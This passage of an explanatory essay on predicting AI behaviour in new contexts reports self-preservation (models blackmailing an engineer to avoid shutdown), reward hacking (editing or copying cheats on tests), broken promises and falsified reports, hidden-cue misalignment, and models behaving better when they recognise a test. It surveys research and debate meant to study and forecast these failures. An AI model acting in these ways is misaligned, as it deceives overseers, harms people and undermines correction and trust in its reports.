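In the formula, early goals persist because the second stage of training raises the new goal's value to 1.43 and then stops, affecting the old goal only through whatever connection S makes between their features. Suppose one agent is trained only on a red cross, and another is trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. With the fitted numbers, both have an 81% chance of reaching a red cross that is alone in the maze, so tests in such mazes would not distinguish them, however many were run. If the maze also contains a blue diamond, the first agent should prefer the red cross in 96% of the cases where it reaches either object, and the second in only 57%.

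The formula also accounts for the weaker learning when goals share a feature. After training on a red diamond, the agent already gives a red cross a value of about 0, compared with −1.38 for an untrained agent. Training on the red cross in the second stage then has to change that value only about half as much, so it changes the hidden numbers about half as much.

### History or a sample of choices

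The table compares how well three kinds of evidence predict which of two objects an agent prefers: its full training history, only the last stage of that training, and a sample of its own choices in two-object mazes. The error is the average difference between the predicted and actual share of choices, excluding runs where the agent reached neither object.

| Basis for the forecast | Average error | Favorite correct |
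|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for both objects | 21.1 points | – |
| Last training stage only | 16.1 points | 71.7% |
| Both stages, ignoring their order | 13.6 points | 78.6% |
| Both stages in order | 13.2 points | 79.0% |
| The agent's other choices | 9.2 points | 89.7% |

The comparison gives the forecasts from training history an advantage, because Brown and Young calculated them on the same data they used to fit the model, while the forecasts from the agent's other choices were for held-out pairs. The agent's other choices still predicted its behavior better. When the forecasts from the full history also had to include the possibility that the agent would reach neither object, they got the favorite right in 87.71% of pairs, again on the fitted data.

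The model doesn't seem to have simply memorized that data. Its overall error was almost the same for agents whose training histories were left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also did much better on agents with two stages than a guess of equal chances would.

Knowing the order of the stages added surprisingly little, even though reversing it could change some agents a lot. Brown and Young suggest that order effects account for only a small part of the overall variation, and that their model may not fully capture them.

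Predicting from training history still requires tests of related agents in the new kind of situation. Brown and Young could set the 57 numbers only because they had watched many other agents choose between two objects. A developer with a complete training history but no such tests would not know, for example, that crosses count for more than red. Once those tests exist, the developer can make a rough forecast for a new agent before running it.

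### Would a retrained agent do the same?

Brown and Young's agents all used the same type of network and the same training algorithm, and worked in simple mazes after one or two stages of training. Earlier research had found that networks of this type tend to favor shape, so another type might rank the features differently. The model also calculates an object's value as the sum of its features' values. It can't represent an agent that likes red crosses and blue diamonds but dislikes red diamonds and blue crosses, because the two pairs contain the same four features and must therefore have the same total value.

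Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed. They argue that many closely related training histories partly make up for this. That is reasonable for average patterns, such as the influence of shape. But it doesn't show how much two agents with the same history but different seeds would differ, and latent policy gradients would give both the same forecast.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that the difference can be large. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the seed, and tested each one on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Neither its training history nor the behavior of the other 511 agents gave any reason to expect this, so a tester would have had to offer that agent the choice to find out.

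## Which changes of context alter the conduct of language models

A language model's behavior can change with its instructions, the files it opens and the messages it gets from others, even if the task and the model's parameters stay the same. Researchers study this much as they study maze agents, by putting one model in two situations and comparing what it does. In some of these experiments, no amount of earlier behavior could have revealed the difference, while in others a short test that nobody had run would have found it.

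### From chat to action

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas, with access to emails and tools. Models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. The training meant to make these models harmless had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so their good behavior in chats gave little basis for predicting how they would behave as agents.

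Kutasov and colleagues think that when this training gave the model too little guidance, it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so a tester who used only one name would have had little reason to expect the difference.

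They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in several ways to try to fix the problem. The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
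| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that also discuss the ethics | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two versions look equally safe on these tests. But on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misconduct, training on test-like dilemmas brought no improvement, while the version trained on advice did best. The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic trained it on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

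A low score on the blackmail test is weaker evidence about other situations if the developers trained the model on cases like those in the test. It is also hard to guess which training will carry over. The advice data looked much less like the tests than the dilemma data did, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without that step misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

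Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey writes that it often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, and on stories about AIs behaving well, improved behavior even after further reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Models trained on documents about good AIs and models trained on documents about bad AIs did not differ substantially on more realistic chat and agent tests.

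In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to find training methods against ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already existed for all ten failures, so these results are weaker evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure.

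A model's earlier training can also change the effect of later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents explaining a different set of principles, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The two models could then generalize to different values. A forecaster who knew only the shared training examples would have predicted the same conduct from both.

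Nobody had measured the original failure in these tests, though anyone could have found it by giving the model tools and a dilemma. Developers can measure whether a fix carries over to new situations, but only if they keep some of their tests out of training.

### Traces of the training data

A model can also behave well in general but badly when a prompt resembles certain parts of its training data. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to lie, praise Nazis and give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three of the proposed remedies and found that each can hide the bad behavior without removing it.

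Researchers asked each model the same open questions with and without a cue from the training data. One cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats | Python format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Python format | Near zero | 0.41% |
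| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% ordinary recipes | Fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | A teaching purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |

The remedies still helped. After ten thousand harmless chats, very little misconduct remained even with the cue, and GPT-4o hardly reacted to the teaching cue. But someone who tested only ordinary questions would have predicted almost no misconduct in any context.

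A larger random test might not have helped much. Suppose one prompt in a thousand asks for an answer in Python format, and a tester tries 1,000 random prompts on the first model in the table. If the model answers every ordinary prompt well, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer is only about 20%. The tester would do far better to search the training data for features that distinguish the bad examples, and then write 100 prompts with those features.

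Even testers who know the cue can't always predict misconduct by extending a curve. With the Python cue, misconduct averaged over all the questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code in the training data, but on one question it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three key shares, and the difference between peak and trough was too large to be chance.

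The third remedy, inoculation prompting, produced stranger cues. During training, developers add an instruction that makes the bad behavior seem requested or appropriate, hoping the model will behave well once the instruction is gone. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset from Betley and colleagues' 2025 paper on "weird generalization". The dataset mixes about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers, such as a favorite composer, match the life of Adolf Hitler. All 90 questions ask for the same unusual answer format. A model trained on this dataset normally acts like ChatGPT, but it can take on Hitler's identity and become broadly misaligned when a user asks for that format.

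Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. With inoculation, the models from nine of ten training runs almost never did so when the training instruction was absent. When Dubiński and colleagues put the instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The rate also rose substantially when they used an instruction that said the opposite, or some that shared only a few words with the original.

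These results are harder to foresee than the ones for insecure code. A developer who reads the training data would think of testing the unusual format and the original instruction, but probably not an instruction that forbids what the original one asked for. Testing another model that differs only in its random seed may not help either. With one loosely related instruction, some of these models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90% of answers.

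Training a model on its own answers sometimes reduces the problem. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When the instruction later appeared with unrelated questions, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had been trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not substantially help.

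### When the grader and the developer disagree

Reinforcement learning often relies on a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's answers. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to do what the developer wants, as with Friedl and colleagues' two code-judging agents.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two aims by changing what a model believed about the grader. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. The method has three steps:

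1. Write thousands of artificial memos, articles and papers describing a world where the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Write a second set in which the two preferences are swapped.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what each party wants, but never show a model acting on it.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

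The documents had to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what someone else wants. If they had described only the grader's preference for a certain style of code, a model might have adopted that style because it inferred that users like it too.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can't finish its work without that tool. The table shows how often two versions of o3 broke the promise.

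| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise at a rate close to the 87% in the table. A tester who saw only this behavior could not have known that the rate would drop to 9% if the model came to believe the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

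For most comparisons Højmark and colleagues used log-odds, which stretch out both ends of the percentage scale as probits do: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Let R₁ be the rate of some behavior when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and R₂ the rate when their wishes are swapped:

gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)

For the broken promises, the gap is about 0.7 in the early version and 4.2 in the late one.

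Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late version was simply better at absorbing documents. Using harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, they set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law against each other in pairs. Averaged over 14 tests, the gap grew during the run in every pair that included the grader, but changed comparatively little in the other pairs. If the late version were just learning more from every document, the gap should have changed more in those pairs too.

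Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but for a model trained to please users, it slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible but leaves some doubt about small gaps, though less about a gap of 78 points. The main weakness is that the method creates a new model through extra training, which may have changed more than the model's beliefs about graders.

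The size of the effect does not carry over well from one model to another, even when the direction does. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat by editing the tests for their code. On one coding choice, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

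### What teammates do

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. The instructions were not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not finish. One way to cheat was to write code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer that test required.

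Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then formed teams whose members could open a record of their teammates' code submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats in these teams arose by themselves. A problem that tempted one agent to cheat probably tempted its teammates too. A better test comes from an experiment in which Vaid chose how many accepted cheats to put in the record:

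| Model | No cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The first cheat has by far the largest effect, so a tester could not have extrapolated these curves from mild conditions. The 44% for gpt-5.6-luna is also much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, likely because one sentence in the team instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated.

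An accepted cheat seems to influence other agents both by showing them how to cheat and by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code in the record stayed the same. But when an AI reviewer judged the cheats and rejected nearly all of them, 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Showing single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

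Changes of context can also interact, so testing them one at a time is not enough. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted. Someone who tested the warning only with unlabeled cheats would have overestimated how well it works.

All the agents had fixed parameters, so any lasting effect had to come from what they could still read. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six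 neighbors and nothing was marked as accepted. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of the agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

The low rate for agents working alone would have led to a very wrong forecast for teams, but only because nobody had yet tested the same model in a team. In a test with 78 agents in each condition, as in the table, the standard error of a 96% rate is about 2 percentage points. A company could run such a test before letting its agents read each other's work.

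But it would have to test its own model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the Opus 5.5 result doesn't show that Claude models are generally immune.

### When a model recognizes a test

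All these forecasts rely on tests, and a model may behave differently when it treats a situation as a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misconduct on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Researchers then partly suppressed the model's sense of being tested through steering, which means changing the numbers inside a network while it runs, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

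If a model completes 1,000 tests without misbehaving, one would normally conclude with 95% confidence that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 0.3%. That bound applies only to situations the model identifies as tests, because the record may include none that it identifies as real.

The 8% is not a forecast for real use either. Steering may have disturbed the model in other ways, and it only partly removed the recognition, so the true figure could be lower or higher. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic had also trained this model on dilemmas like those in its tests. That training may have taught it to behave well in scenes that look staged, but the steering experiment can't show where the habit came from.

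A model's recognition that it is being tested can spoil even a test designed to detect that recognition. Højmark and colleagues show hand-picked transcripts in which a model worked out that the test compared the grader's wishes with the user's. One model sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that choice, so it gave the same answer as a model that cares about users. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues put the grader's wishes into training documents instead of the prompt. They warn that more capable models may come to notice that method too.

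Testers can look for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in a model's written reasoning, but models sometimes recognize a test without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. So removing every test in which a model voices suspicion would still leave some that it had recognized.

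Developers can compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its real use. For common behavior, such as cheating on programming problems, this could show whether the tests match real use. It would help much less with blackmail, because a model in ordinary use rarely has both access to an engineer's secrets and a reason to use them.

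## New capabilities and new options

A model that has never had access to anyone's secrets has no record of either using them for blackmail or deciding against it. A capability-unlocking shift can provide that access in two ways. A developer may give the model a new option, such as the password to an account containing secrets, or the model may gain a new skill, such as breaking into the account without the password.

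A new option often comes at a known time because somebody grants it, so a careful developer can run tests first. A new skill can develop during training or while the system is working, and people may not notice it until the system uses it.

When a system gains a new capability or a new option, there are no past instances of the act to extrapolate from. If the system couldn't do something before, its never having done it is no evidence that it would hold back once it could. Bellot and colleagues' lowest preference gap is −1 for conditions absent from the record, so their theorem can't rule out any act there either.

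### A threshold without warning

Suppose an act gains a system 10 points if it succeeds and costs it 90 if it fails, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the chance of success is p, the act's expected value is:

10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

A perfect maximizer, which always picks the act with the highest expected value, never tries this act while p is below 0.9 and always tries it once p is above 0.9. Its skill could rise from 0.5 to 0.89 over many months with no change in its behavior, and a further rise to 0.91 would then make it try the act every time.

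Real systems rarely choose so exactly. A common way to model noisy choice is the logistic function, where k controls how strictly the system follows its estimate of the value:

chance of trying the act = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(100p − 90)))

| Chance of success | Expected value | Perfect maximizer | Noisy choice (k = 0.1) | Stricter choice (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −40 | Never | 1.8% | Practically never |
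| 0.7 | −20 | Never | 12% | Practically never |
| 0.8 | −10 | Never | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0.9 | 0 | Indifferent | 50% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 5 | Always | 62% | 99.3% |

With k = 0.1, a tester who gives the system 200 opportunities while p is still 0.5 has a 97% chance of seeing at least one attempt. The tester can also forecast the chance of an attempt at higher p, because its log-odds rise linearly with p. Extrapolating the log-odds from p = 0.5 and 0.7 gives the correct 50% at p = 0.9, whereas extrapolating the percentages gives only 22%.

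With k = 1, the same 200 opportunities at p = 0.8 have less than a 1% chance of producing an attempt. The warning therefore depends on noise in the system's choices, and a system that gets better at choosing gives less warning.

Overestimating p can also give a warning. The system acts on its own estimate, so one that estimates its chance of success at 95% when the actual chance is 50% will try the act early and fail half the time. A system that estimates its own chances accurately won't make this mistake.

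Noise in a system's record doesn't help predict what the system will do with a new option. If p would have been 0.95 all along but the system lacked the password, the record contains no attempts on that account, and the rate jumps to 62% on the day the system gets the password.

A tester could measure p directly by asking the system to perform the act in a setting with no penalty for failure. If the tester also knows the payoffs, this would show how close the system is to the threshold. If the penalty for failure fell from 90 points to 10, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and a system with a p of 0.8 might start to act without any gain in skill.

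### Extending small probabilities

Language models usually supply some noise, because they pick their words partly at random. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to predict failures that a test is too short to show. Their method has five steps:

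1. Collect a test set of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. For a specific harmful sentence, the model's own word probabilities give this figure. For a broader behavior, the tester samples many answers to the same query.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
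4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000.

The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the far end of the curve approaches a standard shape called a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on this scale. This means −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

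Suppose −ln p is 8 for the worst query in 100 and 4 for the worst query in 1,000. Then the last two rows of the table are forecasts.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

An ordinary test with one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would most likely have found no harmful answers. The forecast is that at least one of 100,000 queries will get a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

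Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. A forecast of 1% meets that standard if the truth is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, which is imprecise but still useful for judging whether a failure will be one in a million or one in a hundred. Across all their settings, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

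They also tested whether unusual instructions from developers would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer under any instruction were off by an average of 5 percentage points. On questions where no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative, the average error was 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18. Developers most need forecasts in these cases. Choosing an answer from a list also may not show what a model would do as an agent.

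The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues studied only growth in the number of queries, and they point out that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. The method also needs a probability above zero. For an act the system can't perform, p is 0 and the score is minus infinity, which can't be plotted on the line. The method can therefore reveal a rare tendency already present during the test, but it can't forecast what the system will do after it acquires a new skill.

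### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Forecasting a new skill is easier if the skill improves gradually. A dispute over whether new skills improve gradually began with the language models of 2020 to 2022, which were far less capable than today's.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters, when its score rose sharply. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that a different design might be needed. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without such a design change, so a forecaster who had extended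 GPT-3's flat curve would have been wrong.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring produced the jumps in measured ability. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability q solves the problem with probability q¹⁰, which is 0.1% at q = 0.5, 35% at q = 0.9 and 90% at q = 0.99. At q = 0.5, a test of 100 problems would usually show a score of zero, although the model gets half the steps right.

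A forecaster who measures single steps can do much better. Suppose the error rate per step halves with each new model, from 40% to 20% to 10%. The three models' scores on whole problems are 0.6%, 11% and 35%, which look like the start of a sudden takeoff. If the error rate halves again, the next model will score 60%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the answer exactly, and the other gives full credit or none on multiple-choice questions.

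Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that exact matching hides gradual gains, but they doubted that it explained everything. The choice of measure also depends on the purpose of the forecast. A sum with one wrong digit can be off by thousands, and the correct digits don't help someone who needs the right total. Smooth progress per step is useful because it helps forecast the strict score, which may still be the one that matters.

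Later work found jumps that remain even when scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of exam questions during training. Performance began to improve only when the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. This was true of both accuracy and the probability that the models gave to the right answer, which can change gradually. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can't solve without a minimum number of layers, however the task is scored.

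### The same size with different luck

Some jumps in capability may come from plotting only one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add the 40-digit numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. A researcher who trained one network per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on which cluster each run fell into.

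The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. One change was still abrupt, since no run with fewer than three layers succeeded and a cluster of successful runs appeared at three. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so an ability can first become possible at a size well below the one at which it typically appears.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. They replaced its last layers with random numbers 80 times and retrained it each time on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% nearly all scored at least as well as guessing. This is weaker evidence about important abilities, because the groups differed mainly in whether a copy had learned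 to answer in the required format. Nobody has repeated the full training of a leading model hundreds of times to check whether the pattern holds there.

If this account is right, the best possible forecast for some skills is a probability. A developer might know that 30% of training runs at a given size will produce a model with a certain skill, but not whether the next run will.

### Forecasting a skill before it appears

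*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during a single training run. As of late 2026, it was still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the metric, the data subset or the prompt changes, and whether a known mechanism explains it.

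A sudden change in behavior can also have a gradual cause. In grokking, a small network quickly memorizes its training examples but stays near chance on new ones for a long time, then improves sharply. Researchers who examined the internals of networks trained on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock) found that the part that solves new problems had been growing while performance on them was still near chance, though no one could have seen this from the networks' answers alone. Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers first study the finished network to learn what to measure, then look for it in earlier versions.

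Snell and colleagues forecast whether a larger model will have an ability without extra training on the task. Extra training makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. They measure how this shift depends on the amount of extra training and use the pattern to make their forecasts, which reach models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is a modest distance, since the largest GPT-3 used about 13 times as much computation as the version with 13 billion parameters.

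Forecasts based on intuition can fare badly. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tested a prediction, written down in advance, about which step up in model size would clearly improve restraint when giving advice. The prediction failed in all four families of proprietary models. Emotional calibration did improve markedly, but at steps that varied by family. The researchers note that if they hadn't recorded their prediction, they could have explained afterwards why emotional calibration was the trait to watch.

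A skill is therefore most predictable when a tester can break it into parts that weaker systems already perform to some degree. This is possible for a ten-step task if the tester can score each step separately, but not for a task that depends on an idea no existing system has produced.

### Why new skills might outrun the intended goal

The threshold example assumed the payoffs were known. To predict how a system will treat an option nobody has seen it face, a forecaster also needs to know how the system values the result. If training produced an aligned system, meaning one with the aims people intended, and those aims cover the new option, its behavior may be easy to predict.

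In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects that some AI will eventually do well in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, well enough that it could reshape the world. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that good behavior learned earlier will not carry over with the new skills. Critics dispute each premise of the argument, and Steven Byrnes reviews both sides in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025).

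**Skills can spread far beyond training.** Soares points to humans, who reached the moon even though natural selection never rewarded rocket engineering. Critics answer that culture may explain this, and that AI already learns from human culture. Byrnes attributes a version of this reply to Quintin Pope, who notes that people pass on far more ideas than other animals do, and that language models can take in ideas at a similar rate. Byrnes thinks the reply leaves out two other ingredients of progress: selecting the ideas that hold up and building on them without limit. On this view, an AI that combined all three could go far beyond what people know.

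Byrnes wrote that public AI models did not yet do this to any significant degree, and that no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI has since proved such conjectures. But software can check a mathematical proof, and Byrnes's claim is mainly about fields with no such check, such as law or military strategy.

**Training can correct false beliefs without correcting aims.** Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic works everywhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, adds that a false belief leads to failed predictions, which training then corrects. But an aim causes no such failures if it differs from the intended one only in untested situations, as the CoinRun agent's proxy goal did.

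Byrnes attributes the opposite argument, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, to Pope and Beren Millidge. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a "super-plague" can still firmly oppose making one. Training can therefore cover acts that neither the AI nor its trainers could carry out, and an AI that is unsure can ask or act cautiously.

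This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to know what people would think of a new act, but a weaker reason to expect it to care. Knowing people's preferences is a capability, and an AI could predict them perfectly while pursuing something else. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the same distinction in arguing that the main obstacle is not that AIs will be confused about what their supervisors want. So the disagreement is largely about whether training on human preferences leads an AI to pursue those preferences or only to know them.

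**New skills can weaken trained habits.** Soares imagines a team that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. He expects this habit to give way once the AI understands its situation more broadly and can see that being shut down would interfere with almost any aim it has. Optimists reply that an AI with good motives will apply its new skills only to the task it was given, such as refactoring code. Byrnes doesn't know how to ensure that it won't also apply them to its own drives, but he regards this step as "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

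**Human evolution is a precedent.** Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, and people later invented contraception. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace respond that people still want children and have not died out, so the outcome may not be so bad when judged by reproductive success.

### The designer who came back

Byrnes thinks evolution is too unlike AI training to support much of an argument, and proposes a different comparison, in which an imaginary designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. Ev gives them drives that serve this purpose, such as a liking for sweet food, and tests them in the Africa of the time, where they do well. Ev leaves and returns in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and birth control pills.

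The drives are the same as before, but people have changed the set of available acts through the ideas and tools they accumulated. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. Better tests in ancient Africa would not have helped Ev much, because nobody there could choose ice cream over fruit.

Byrnes says the story leaves open what Ev wanted, so we can't tell whether Ev should be pleased with the result. That matters less to a forecaster, because a forecast that missed the result was wrong even if Ev is pleased.

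One objection is that Ev left for 100,000 years, whereas human developers can supervise an AI while it works and examine its internal processes. Byrnes agrees that supervision during use could make a difference, and attributes much of the dispute to different assumptions about it. People who review each new idea can say what they think of a new option as soon as it appears, but an AI that works alone through thousands of discoveries will meet options that nobody has had a chance to judge. Byrnes expects people to build AIs that work alone in this way, and leans towards pessimism.

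A reader of the review offered two more reasons for optimism. The first is that language models learn from millions of descriptions of what people value, a far more detailed guide than a few drives for food and comfort. The second is that progress may be gradual, so developers could correct each generation before building the next. Byrnes replied that evidence from systems before the sharp left turn cannot settle what happens after it.

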